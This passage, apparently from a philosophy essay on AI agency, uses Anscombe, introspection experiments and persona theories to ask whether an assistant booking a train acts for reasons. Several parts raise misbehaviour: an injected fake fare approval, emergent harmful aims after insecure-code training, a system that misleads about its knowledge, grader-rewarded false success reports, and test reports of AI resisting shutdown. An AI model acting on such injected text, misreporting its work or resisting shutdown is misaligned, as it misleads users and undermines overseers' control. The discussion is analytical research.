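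Anscombe calls the knowledge that corresponds to the shopper's list *practical knowledge* and describes it as "the cause of what it understands". The detective's knowledge depends on what happens in the shop, whereas the shopper's knowledge helps to make it happen. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that practical knowledge involves intention much as ordinary knowledge involves belief.

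Anscombe accepts that people use their senses when they act. She points out, though, that she can write with her eyes shut and still say what she is writing. Her eyes help her keep the letters legible and on the line, but they aren't how she knows which words she is writing.

### The carbon copies

The standard objection to Anscombe's thesis comes from Davidson. A man writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He can't see the lower sheets and doubts that he is pressing hard enough for the tenth. If he is in fact making ten legible copies, he is doing so intentionally but doesn't know it. According to Kneer's *Success and Knowledge in action*, this example has led philosophers to reject the thesis almost universally. Kneer also raises the objection that someone who is still acting can't know that she is bringing about the result, because it isn't yet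 settled whether she will succeed.

The second objection has a fairly good answer. A woman can be walking to the station even if a cyclist knocks her down before she gets there. So she can know that she is walking to the station without knowing that she will arrive.

The copier is a harder case. We could ask what he would do if he found that the tenth sheet was blank. If he would press harder and start again, he is keeping track of the copies and will know about them before he stops. But he may have only one chance to make the copies, and making them would still seem intentional. We could instead say that he knows only what he intends, or only that he is trying. Özaltun (2016) argues against this answer because Anscombe meant knowledge of what actually happens, not of something inside the agent.

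The example doesn't refute a more modest claim, which Davidson himself accepted, that an agent must know what he is doing under *some* description. The copier knows without watching his hand that he is writing and pressing hard. Ana's AI assistant is like the copier when it pays for her ticket, since it can't tell whether the payment has gone through until the booking site replies. That doesn't matter if it has practical knowledge under a narrower description, such as "requesting the 8:10 to Lyon".

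### An agent that reads its own transcript

The assistant can answer "Why?". If asked why it opened the booking site, it will say that it was looking for a train. If asked why it wanted a train, it will say that Ana has to be in Lyon by noon. These answers fit together as the pumper's do.

However, the assistant's working text contains Ana's message and each of the assistant's requests and their results. A different model could read the same text and give the same answers about the assistant, even though it had taken no part in the work. That model would be in the detective's position, and the assistant might be too.

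In "The First Person", Anscombe imagined people who really are in this position. *What am I and What am I doing?* connects that paper with her theory of intention. Everyone in the imagined society has the letter A stamped on the inside of their wrist, and they use "A" as a name to report their own actions, which they learn about by observation. One of them might see a hand with an A on its wrist opening a door, and report that A is opening a door. The report is accurate and is about the speaker, but we don't find out that we are opening doors by looking for our names. A model that finds out what it has done by reading the lines marked as its own would be like these people.

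The shopping lists suggest a way to look for a difference. Suppose the assistant reports that it has booked a refundable ticket, but the receipt shows that the ticket is non-refundable. If it only corrects the report, it is behaving like the detective. If it cancels the purchase and books the right ticket, it is treating the purchase as the mistake. But this isn't enough for practical knowledge, because a thermostat, which knows nothing, also changes the room to match its setting. To find out whether a model has any knowledge of its actions besides what it can read, researchers have to change its internal states while leaving the text unchanged.

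### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026) reports an experiment of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. The experiment uses *prefilling*, in which a user writes the beginning of a model's reply and the model continues as if it had written those words.

The researcher shows the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asks for the first word it thinks of as it reads. The researcher then writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

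In the second version, the text is exactly the same, but the researcher adds a pattern that represents bread to the model's internal activity while it reads the sentence. To find this pattern, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(w) over 100 other words w

He then replaced the model's activity h at one layer with h + s × v(bread), where s is the strength of the injection. If the layer and strength are suitable, the model now often accepts "bread" as the word it meant to say. It may even invent an explanation of why the sentence made it think of bread.

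Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and had another model judge whether each answer disowned the word. Several controls make the result more convincing. Injecting the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so the injection wasn't just confusing the model or making it agree with everything. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, while the model read the question, didn't work either. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't replaced what it read.

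The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models tested, and weaker in many of the others. It was limited to layers around a point slightly past the middle of the network. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 had to notice that someone had injected a "thought" and name it, and Lindsey gives its success rate as about 20 per cent. The standard Claude models never reported a thought in that test in 100 trials without an injection.

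These results suggest that the models judge whether they meant a word partly by using something left over from their earlier processing, not just by rereading the text. But Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and may rest on simple, specialised mechanisms. A small component that compares the word in the reply with the word the model had been about to produce would be enough to explain this result. The experiment also used only one form of question and relied on injected patterns, which never occur in normal use. Anthropic has since replaced all of these models.

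### Replications and criticism

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar effect in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B without adding any artificial pattern. They told the model to answer a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text and uses them later. The researchers swapped the stored results for one request with those for another.

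In one version, the model answered "Think of a food" freely, and the researchers replaced the stored results for that request with those for "Describe haggis". The model had chosen its own topic but wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. They produced this mistake in all eight subject areas they tried. In the opposite version, they prefilled the answer with "Haggis is" and made the same replacement, so that the stored results matched the prefilled words. Before the replacement, the model gave the correct verdict, "prefilled", a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five areas they used for this version. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

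The exchange worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit kind of recognition. Models further trained as assistants predict the next word more confidently when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. This difference depends partly on an internal measure of how surprising the latest word was, which the explicit verdict doesn't use. The study used simple requests and fairly old models. It didn't cover agents, whose own words alternate with web pages and files that other people wrote.

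Most of the criticism in 2026 concerns the test with injected thoughts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. They may have noticed only that something was odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (2026) finds that open models can notice an injection without being able to identify what it was about, and that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes the apparent success of a much smaller model to a general shift towards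 answering "yes".

None of these explanations fits the prefilling experiment very well. If the model were responding only to oddness, or had just become more likely to say "yes", injecting an unrelated word should have worked as well as injecting "bread". *Latent Introspection* (2026) also somewhat supports the idea that models can use earlier internal states. It injected a concept into an open model only during the first part of a conversation, and the model's later answers still showed some sign of it, although the earlier text was the same with and without the injection.

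Singh and colleagues have a deeper objection, though, which also applies here. They think introspection in the strong sense requires a state that is *about* another of the system's states. A program could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, without representing itself as having been altered. Similarly, a model could say "that was an accident" whenever a word didn't match a stored pattern, without representing itself as having intended anything. Lindsey agrees that his experiments don't directly show that a model has such representations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) points out that detecting an anomaly could still be the first stage of an introspective report, so finding a simple detector doesn't settle whether the model is introspecting.

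### Monitoring and practical knowledge

If the question is only whether an AI system can monitor itself accurately, the prefilling experiments are modest evidence that it can, at least in simple cases. Tampering with a monitor's records can fool it, but that doesn't show it is useless the rest of the time. If an attacker slipped the sentence "Ana has approved a fare of 200 euros" into the assistant's earlier messages, an assistant that recognised that it hadn't written the sentence might refuse to pay. The value of this ability depends on how often the assistant catches such sentences and how often it wrongly rejects sentences it did write, and nobody has measured either in long tasks like Ana's booking.

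Anscombe's standard is much harder to meet. When the model accepts "bread" as its own word, it is wrong about what happened, because the researcher chose the word. Its answer also comes after the word appears and plays no part in producing it. The model is like the people who defended a choice of photograph they hadn't made. Even when its answer is right, a model that checks a word against a stored trace is consulting a record, as the detective consults his list, although the model's record is internal. Anscombe didn't think people know their intentions by looking up something inside themselves.

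In ordinary use, however, nobody prefills the reply, so the internal activity that the model later draws on may be the same activity that produced the word. Lindsey calls the model's predictions of its own next words its "intentions", because the software picks the words from those predictions. The predictions therefore help to cause what they predict, which sounds a little like knowledge that is "the cause of what it understands".

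But a prediction can make itself come true without being practical knowledge. Someone lying in bed may stay awake because she is convinced she won't sleep, yet she isn't staying awake intentionally. Like the student who hasn't revised, she has evidence for her prediction but no reason for acting. For the model's prediction to be more like the protester's announcement, it would have to depend on what the model is trying to achieve, and the model would have to correct its output when that output didn't match the prediction.

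There is evidence for parts of this. When researchers changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it planned a rhyme, it wrote different words. In the prefilling experiments, changing a model's internal activity changed what it said it had meant. But these experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet shown that a single state both guides what an agent does and informs its answer to "Why?". In Ana's assistant, such a state might represent "get a refundable ticket". If researchers changed it to "get the cheapest ticket" without changing the text, the assistant should buy the cheapest ticket and, when Ana asked why, say it had been looking for the lowest price. If it bought the cheapest ticket but told her it had been looking for a refundable one, it would be describing the task in its transcript rather than what it was doing.

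## Which thing is the agent, and does it only imitate human agents?

When Ana books her own ticket to Lyon, the same person wants to be there by noon, chooses the 8:10 and pays for it. Theories of action assume this unity. For Davidson, the desire and belief that make up a primary reason must belong to the same agent. If I want light and only you know which switch works, neither of us has a primary reason to press it. For Bratman, a planning agent must persist from the decision to the action. But "Ana's assistant" could refer to a file of trained numbers, a single conversation, a character with a name and a manner, or a system made up of a model, tools and memory. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call the choice between such candidates the *individuation problem*. They point out that it arises even for someone who thinks AI minds are only a useful fiction, since she still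 has to say which outputs belong to the same fictional mind.

### Four candidates

The trained numbers, or *weights*, hold general knowledge, such as that refundable fares usually cost more, and dispositions. They stay the same until the developer retrains or retires the model. But they contain nothing about Ana, and they serve many other conversations at once. A hotel may be using them to get the highest price for a room while Ana's assistant uses them to get the lowest, so if the weights were the agent, it would be negotiating against itself. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many users' conversations together.

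The running conversation is a more promising candidate. If anything takes account of Ana's request and intends to book the 8:10, the conversation does, and it lasts from her first message to the last reply. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version of this answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He thinks we talk to a *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single machine holds it.

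Chalmers calls the thing we talk to a *quasi-agent* with *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. He calls these states "cheap", in a passage quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, because even a robot vacuum with a map of the flat has them. So his account identifies a candidate for the agent, but leaves open whether it acts for reasons.

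Some products pass a conversation from one model to another halfway through. Chalmers counts this as the same thread, but Beckmann and Butlin think the second model is a new mind. It can't use the intermediate results that the first model stored, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and produce its own. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch in the middle of the rhyme about the carrot, when Claude has written "His hunger" and is planning to end the line with "rabbit". The new model receives the words without the plan, and may end the line with "habit" instead. If Ana's assistant had settled on the 8:10 but hadn't yet written this down, a switch could lose the decision. A written decision would survive, but that wouldn't by itself show that the two models are one mind, since a night nurse can follow a day nurse's notes and still be a different person.

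Jonathan Birch denies that any mind lasts through the conversation. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that this is too little. Keeling and Street (2026) call such views *illusionism*, because they treat the character as a projection in the user's mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results carry much more than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, each prediction after 100 tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. The number of links proves little by itself, since a weather simulation also has many links between its steps. The rhyme example is better evidence, because its links carry something that works like a plan.

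The third candidate is the character, such as a company's branded helpful assistant. It would have traits, such as being careful with other people's money, that show in every conversation until a developer trains them away or a user persuades the model to drop them. Beckmann and Butlin propose two versions. In the first, the agent is the stretch of a conversation during which the model keeps to a character. If someone tricks Ana's assistant into behaving like a swindler, one agent ends and another begins. In the second, every conversation in which a model keeps to the same character belongs to one mind. That mind would be booking Ana's train and a stranger's flight at the same time, but it couldn't use what it learned in one conversation in the other.

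Finally, the agent could be the assembly of model, surrounding software, tools and memory. The assembly holds what outlasts a conversation, such as a note that Ana prefers morning trains and the permission to use her card. It could last for years, even if the company replaced the model, though its character might then change suddenly. Its boundary is also partly a matter of choice. The memory file seems to be part of the assistant and the booking site doesn't, although the assistant reads from and writes to both.

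For the purchase, the agent seems to be the assembly, which includes both the conversation, where any reasons for choosing the 8:10 would be, and the tools that carry out the choice. Similarly, we say that a woman paid for her ticket, not that her brain or her hand did, since neither could have done it alone. If Ana wants to know whether the assistant will stick to its decision, the conversation matters more, and if she wants to know how it will treat other customers, the character matters more. In a person, the counterparts of these three are rarely separate, so philosophers of action never had to decide which one is the agent.

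Asking the assistant what it means by "I" won't do much to settle which thing is the agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments by Douglas and colleagues on whether models can adopt six different ideas of what they are, including the weights, a single instance, a character and the whole system. The paper points out that adopting one of these ideas does not make it true.

### A part in a play

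Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think a chatbot only plays the part of one. They call the model, together with the software that picks its words, a *simulator*, and the characters it produces *simulacra*. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and there is no true voice behind the characters.

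Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to do so may instead give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers. Shanahan and colleagues think that the chatbot holds its character in the same way, as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

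This is a good test, and we could use it on Ana's assistant. If it says it has chosen a train but names a different one each time we regenerate the next reply, it hadn't chosen one. But the result may differ between systems. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could write the object down in a hidden note, and many current models do write hidden reasoning before they reply. They also wrote mainly about models that had only learned to predict text, and thought it unclear how far their account would apply after reinforcement learning.

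Another difficulty with the comparison to acting is that an actor has aims of her own, such as pleasing the audience, which explain why she voices aims she doesn't have. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has any aims. If they are right, nobody is pretending, and we still need to explain why the assistant keeps looking for a refundable fare. They accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, because the money really moves. That is true of the harm the chatbot can do, but we can still ask whether it moved the money intentionally.

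### A move in a game

Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives language models more credit. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance and asks which beliefs and desires we must attribute to a model to predict what it will write. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, where his bride was that day, and which town a Balzac admirer called Sally should visit. He thinks we could predict its answers only by attributing to it the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and by this standard it has millions of beliefs.

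When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing or warning us would satisfy. Frankish therefore attributes just one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the *chat game*. The aim of the game is to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation: informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A language model produces sentences because it "wants" to play this game, just as a chess computer makes moves because it "wants" to play chess. It doesn't advise or warn anyone. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires.

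He then asks why we shouldn't say the same of people, and answers that what people say is part of a much larger pattern of behavior, and we can't predict the whole pattern without attributing many more desires to them. This was a good reason for treating people differently from the ChatGPT of 2023, but Ana's assistant also does things besides talk. The chat game lets us predict that it will write a suitable reply, but not that it will check whether the site has charged the card before retrying a failed payment. To predict that, it helps to suppose that the assistant is trying to get Ana exactly one ticket.

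Frankish could reply that the assistant is now playing a larger game, in which the moves include purchases. But the assistant can win that game only if Ana gets a ticket, so playing it is no longer idle chatter. The assistant's lack of needs doesn't rule out the aim of getting her a ticket, because Frankish attributes a desire to the chess computer, which has no needs either.

### Training as casting

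In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, extend the role-play view to take account of later training. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. On their account, the training made the model more likely to present the sort of character who would write such code. The effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, much as a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully.

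Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency", or whether some of the system's aims lie outside it. On what they call the operating system view, the model has no aims, and runs the Assistant as the laws of physics "run" us. On the opposite view, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Outside conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly behaves like a text predictor with no particular aims, which counts against a strong version of this view. When the researchers gave it the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued them as if they were part of a data file.

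There is also a possibility in between. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads people although neither character lies. So even a complete account of a system's characters could miss something the whole system reliably brings about.

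### Is it only a copy?

The role-play view gives some support to a simpler argument. A language model learned its behaviour from records of what people wrote and did, so its behaviour is a copy of human behaviour. A copy of an action is not an action, just as a photograph of a meal is not a meal.

But a child who learns to tie her shoes by copying her father still really ties them. Imitation explains how she learned the action, but to find out whether she is acting for a goal, we have to look at what controls the action now. Suppose she has watched her brother climb on a chair to get biscuits from a shelf, and someone then moves the biscuits to the table. She may have copied only the movement if she still climbs on the chair, but if she goes to the table, she was after the biscuits.

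Language models sometimes fail this kind of test. The model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes picked up a useless key in some runs but left it alone in most, so it wasn't simply copying how such games usually go.

A better version of the argument starts from a difference between the model and the child. The child wanted biscuits before she copied anyone, so imitation gave her only a way to get them. A model that has only learned to predict text had no wants beforehand, so it would have to get its aims from the text too. And a model can represent an aim without having it. Marks and colleagues quote a story by such a model in which David gives his friend Linda a lukewarm reference for a job he secretly wants himself. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted, but it need not have wanted Linda to fail, just as a human author need not.

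I think this version shows that we can't infer that something has aims just because it talks fluently about them. It doesn't show that imitation can never produce an agent. Ana's assistant differs from David because what happens next doesn't depend only on what would make a plausible story. For example, the booking site may reject the card, and the assistant then has to deal with that.

### Telling a player from an agent

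One kind of evidence is whether an aim stays the same when the character changes. If Ana asks her assistant to talk like a pirate, it should still buy a refundable ticket. Congdon's objection to Chalmers's quasi-beliefs is that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse them. Beckmann and Butlin review similar evidence from Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model "likes" a task. The pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but it becomes strong for the fraudulent email when the model takes on an evil character.

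An experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates this picture. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* was tossing a coin. Heads meant the model would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Before its later training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability over many versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. The model itself may have acquired those preferences, or the character's traits may influence everything the model writes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

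Checking whether an aim stays the same across characters mainly helps us tell whether it belongs to the weights or to a particular character. An aim that changes with the character isn't an aim of the weights, but it could still guide everything the assistant does while that character lasts. We also need to know whether the system keeps promoting the aim when circumstances change. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this kind of stability its main test, and finds the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

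Reinforcement learning provides a second kind of evidence, because it can reinforce behavior for what it achieves, whether or not people behave that way, as it did with AlphaZero. But the result depends on what is rewarded. If a grader reads only the assistant's final message, training rewards a convincing report that it has booked a ticket, whereas if software checks the booking, training rewards getting the ticket. Marks and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much later training gives models new abilities. A useful experiment would give the assistant a task where the usual human method fails and an unusual one works. An agent should change its method rather than keep trying what people normally do, as an imitator should.

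Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that behaviour could ever settle the question. He thinks that to commit yourself to something, you need a place in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you to it, and that when people use language models, only the people have such a place. That may be right about promises and assertions, but a rat can press a lever to get food without anyone holding it to a commitment.

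A competent actor knows when she is on stage, which suggests one more test. Ana could ask her assistant to play a travel agent in a training video and "buy" a ticket to Lyon while her real card is still connected. An assistant that only continued the scene might spend her money, whereas one that kept track of its actions' effects should notice that the purchase would be real and ask her first.

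## Does agency require consciousness or a living body?

If Ana's assistant buys the wrong ticket, Ana may lose her money or miss her meeting, but nothing happens to the assistant. For this reason, some philosophers think the assistant isn't an agent. They may mean that an agent has to keep itself in existence, as living things do, so that some outcomes are good or bad for it. Or they may mean that an agent has to be conscious, so that some outcomes feel good or bad to it. These requirements are separate, since a bacterium has to keep itself alive but few people think it feels anything.

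### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde note in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions of an agent describe a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions from this description, each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

The first is *individuality*, which requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell produces its own membrane, and the reactions inside it keep each other going, so it has a boundary whether or not anyone draws one. Abel and colleagues think an agent's boundary always depends on an observer's choice. But the observer is an agent too, so on that view another observer would have to choose her boundary, and so on.

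The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, requires the system to be the source of what it does. This can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it mean having more influence than the environment throughout the action. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in much the same way, with gravity in charge of both. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the agent sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form:

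dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because each state changes in a way that depends on both. The third breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state, for a time, changes p, one of the conditions that shape F and G. The diver does this when she pushes off and replaces solid ground with free fall.

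The third condition is *normativity*. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they don't serve any goal or norm of hers, so they aren't actions. The table shows four cases from *Defining Agency* and Barandiaran's later verdict on language models.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
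| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No: the mother does the warming | Yes: the kitten needs to stay warm | No |
| Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

The norms have to be the system's own, and Barandiaran and colleagues trace them to self-maintenance. Without sugar, the reactions that make up the bacterium run down and it ceases to exist, so sugar is good for it whatever anyone else thinks. A cold room, by contrast, is a failure only by the standards of the person who set the thermostat, and it doesn't harm the thermostat. This account gives a principled reason to deny that rocks and lecterns have goals. It also denies agency to any system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed, such as DQN, the game-playing program that Butlin counts as an agent. Butlin in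 turn would exclude a bacterium if its swimming didn't depend on learning.

### Language models and risk

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. A model fails the first because people build, run and maintain it. It fails the third because its standards come from training and nothing threatens it if it falls short of them. They cite as evidence that models don't notice their own mistakes unless someone asks, but this is out of date, since models that write out their reasoning now often correct themselves partway through. The main argument still holds, because these models correct themselves by standards that came from training.

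They think a model partly meets the second condition. A prompt starts the model, and its answer follows from that input. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so a model with tools and notes can influence its own later output. When Ana's assistant opens a booking site, for example, it changes what it will read next.

Barandiaran and Almendros call what models do "purpose-structured", because the models learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, but deny that models have purposes of their own. Barandiaran took the same view in his talk at the 2026 IVADO symposium. According to Facal, he described genuine agents as things to which some outcomes matter. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, used almost the same three conditions at the symposium but applied them less strictly. She thought reinforcement learning systems meet each condition to a limited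 degree, though designers specify the systems' goals.

Birhane and McGann (2024) make a related argument about language in *Large Models of What?*. Like Barandiaran, they take the *enactive* approach, which explains the mind by what living bodies do to sustain themselves. They argue that using language means taking part in a shared activity, with a body and with something at risk. They conclude that language models aren't linguistic agents because they meet none of these conditions.

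Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak". When social media companies began to filter posts about sensitive subjects, users wrote "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". They invented these words because they urgently needed to keep talking to each other. A model can swap words when asked, but Birhane and McGann see no such need behind what it writes.

Birhane and McGann also point out that people in conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds, whereas chatbots rarely do. This is weaker evidence than the argument from risk, because developers can train an assistant to ask questions without giving it anything to lose. The argument from risk is also more general, since it applies to actions such as buying a ticket as well as to conversation. Birhane and McGann don't rule out future artificial linguistic agents, but they think fluent text could never show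 that we had built one.

### Could norms have another source?

Self-maintenance may explain how goals first arose, but it may not be the only thing that can give a system goals now. Coins were once valuable because of the metal in them, but banknotes are valuable without it. Animals may have evolved the capacity to want things because they had to find food, and people can now want things that don't help them survive, such as learning a dead language.

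Some human goals run against survival, as when a hunger striker risks death for a cause. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this because they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that norms needn't concern survival. A network of habits can also sustain itself, since acting on a habit tends to strengthen it. Barandiaran and Almendros think our goals ultimately rest on preserving an identity made up of such habits. On this view, the hunger striker could be preserving her identity at the expense of her body.

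But people also try to change who they are. A man who leaves the religion he grew up in gives up many of his habits and much of his identity. We could say that he is preserving some deeper part of himself, such as his honesty. But if we can always say something like this, it is no longer clear which goals the theory excludes. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive theorists define value and normativity. The shift from keeping a body alive to preserving an identity makes it harder to say what their norms are.

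If habits count, it is also less clear that language models fail to qualify as agents. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model's activity doesn't affect the model itself. That is true of its weights while people are using it. But in reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts change its weights, though training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward someone else chose.

Engineers could also build a machine that has to maintain itself. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot recharges its battery, but it doesn't qualify. A flat battery doesn't harm its program, and the 3-point penalty for running flat is part of the task its designer set. Suppose Ana's assistant has to pay for its own computing out of the commission it earns, and its memory is permanently erased if the money runs out. Its bookings would then fund the computing it needs to make more bookings. Each process would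 depend on another and keep another going, which is roughly what Barandiaran and colleagues require of an individual.

This assistant would have something to lose, but it might choose tickets exactly as before. If it wasn't acting for a reason when it bought the 8:10 ticket under the old arrangement, it is hard to see how changing the way its computing is paid for would make it act for one. Self-maintenance therefore seems to explain what is good or bad *for* a system better than it explains what the system is trying to do.

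### Resistance to shutdown

In some tests, advanced AI systems have appeared to resist being shut down. When audience members raised this at the IVADO symposium, some participants thought it might be a sign of emerging agency. Others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing desires or intentions to a system.

An AI system that resists shutdown isn't maintaining itself in Barandiaran's sense. A bacterium that runs out of food falls apart, whereas a model's weights stay in storage after a shutdown and can be run again. The system may also be protecting its task rather than itself, since an assistant asked to book a ticket can't do so once it is switched off. An experimenter could test this by guaranteeing that another copy would finish the task. If the assistant then stopped resisting, staying on was only a means to getting the ticket. If it kept resisting, it might want to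 keep running, or it might be imitating stories about machines that want to.

Even a real desire to keep running wouldn't meet the biological demand, which is about where a system's norms come from. A system can aim at its own survival without having to do anything to survive. The bacterium, by contrast, has to keep itself going but presumably has no idea of its own survival. Resistance to shutdown could still be evidence of a goal in one of the weaker senses, and it could be dangerous whether or not it makes the system an agent.

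If the biological requirement is correct, current AI systems lack even minimal agency, the lowest of Sebo's three levels. They therefore can't reach the upper two, which add further abilities to it. Dung's profile would still describe real differences between machines, but not differences in agency.

### Agency without intelligence, or the reverse

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that AI systems lack most of what organisms have, but he still calls them agents. On his account, an agent needs only to be able to act without outside direction. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of one of his lectures, describes systems that solve problems and have serious effects "without any understanding, intention,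 or genuine reasoning".

Barandiaran and Almendros argue the reverse of Floridi's view, that language models are better described as "(collective) intelligence without agency". The intelligence is collective because the models draw on what huge numbers of people have written. Barandiaran and Almendros also worry that calling the models agents misplaces our own agency and responsibility.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "agency". Both sides could accept that Ana's assistant paid for the ticket without anyone guiding it, and that it had nothing to lose. Both also reject the popular comparison of language models to parrots, partly because it underrates parrots.

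The disagreement about intelligence has more substance, and Floridi's position on it is harder to defend now than when he wrote. One of his examples was ChatGPT's silly answer when someone asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Such mistakes are weak evidence about current models, which solve much harder problems. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes both parts of Floridi's description, denying that the models lack intelligence and doubting that they are agents, because it calls a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

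### Must desires be felt?

A machine that kept itself going might still feel nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), partly following the philosopher Ned Block, distinguishes three concepts that help clarify the demand for consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, or what a state is like from the inside. A system has *access consciousness* of some information if it can use that information to reason, reflect and control what it does. *Sentience* is experience that feels good or bad.

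One argument that agency requires consciousness appeals to desire. Ana looks forward to seeing Lyon and would be disappointed if she couldn't go. Without such feelings, it may seem that she would have only a tendency to end up in Lyon, which a train also has. But she would still look for another route if her train sold out, compare the trip with other uses of her time, and stay home if she learned that the city was flooded, none of which a train does. On a functional view, a state that plays this role is a desire, whether or not it comes with any feeling.

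Another argument is that acting for reasons may require consciousness. The calculations your brain makes as you reach for a cup are not your reasons for reaching, perhaps because you can't become conscious of them. Barandiaran and Almendros also appeal to experience when they contrast reaching for a bicycle with being blown towards it by the wind. The two feel different, but the feeling may only be how we notice that we are acting. List similarly distinguishes free will from the experience of having it.

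Neither Butlin's conditions for acting for a reason nor Dung's description of reflection mentions experience. Dung defines agency without consciousness for two reasons. Consciousness is so hard to study that including it in the definition would make agency equally hard to study. A separate concept of agency can also explain differences between animals or machines that a theory of consciousness doesn't. These are good reasons to use such a definition in research, but they don't show that a system without experience could have every kind of agency. Dung accepts this and leaves the question open.

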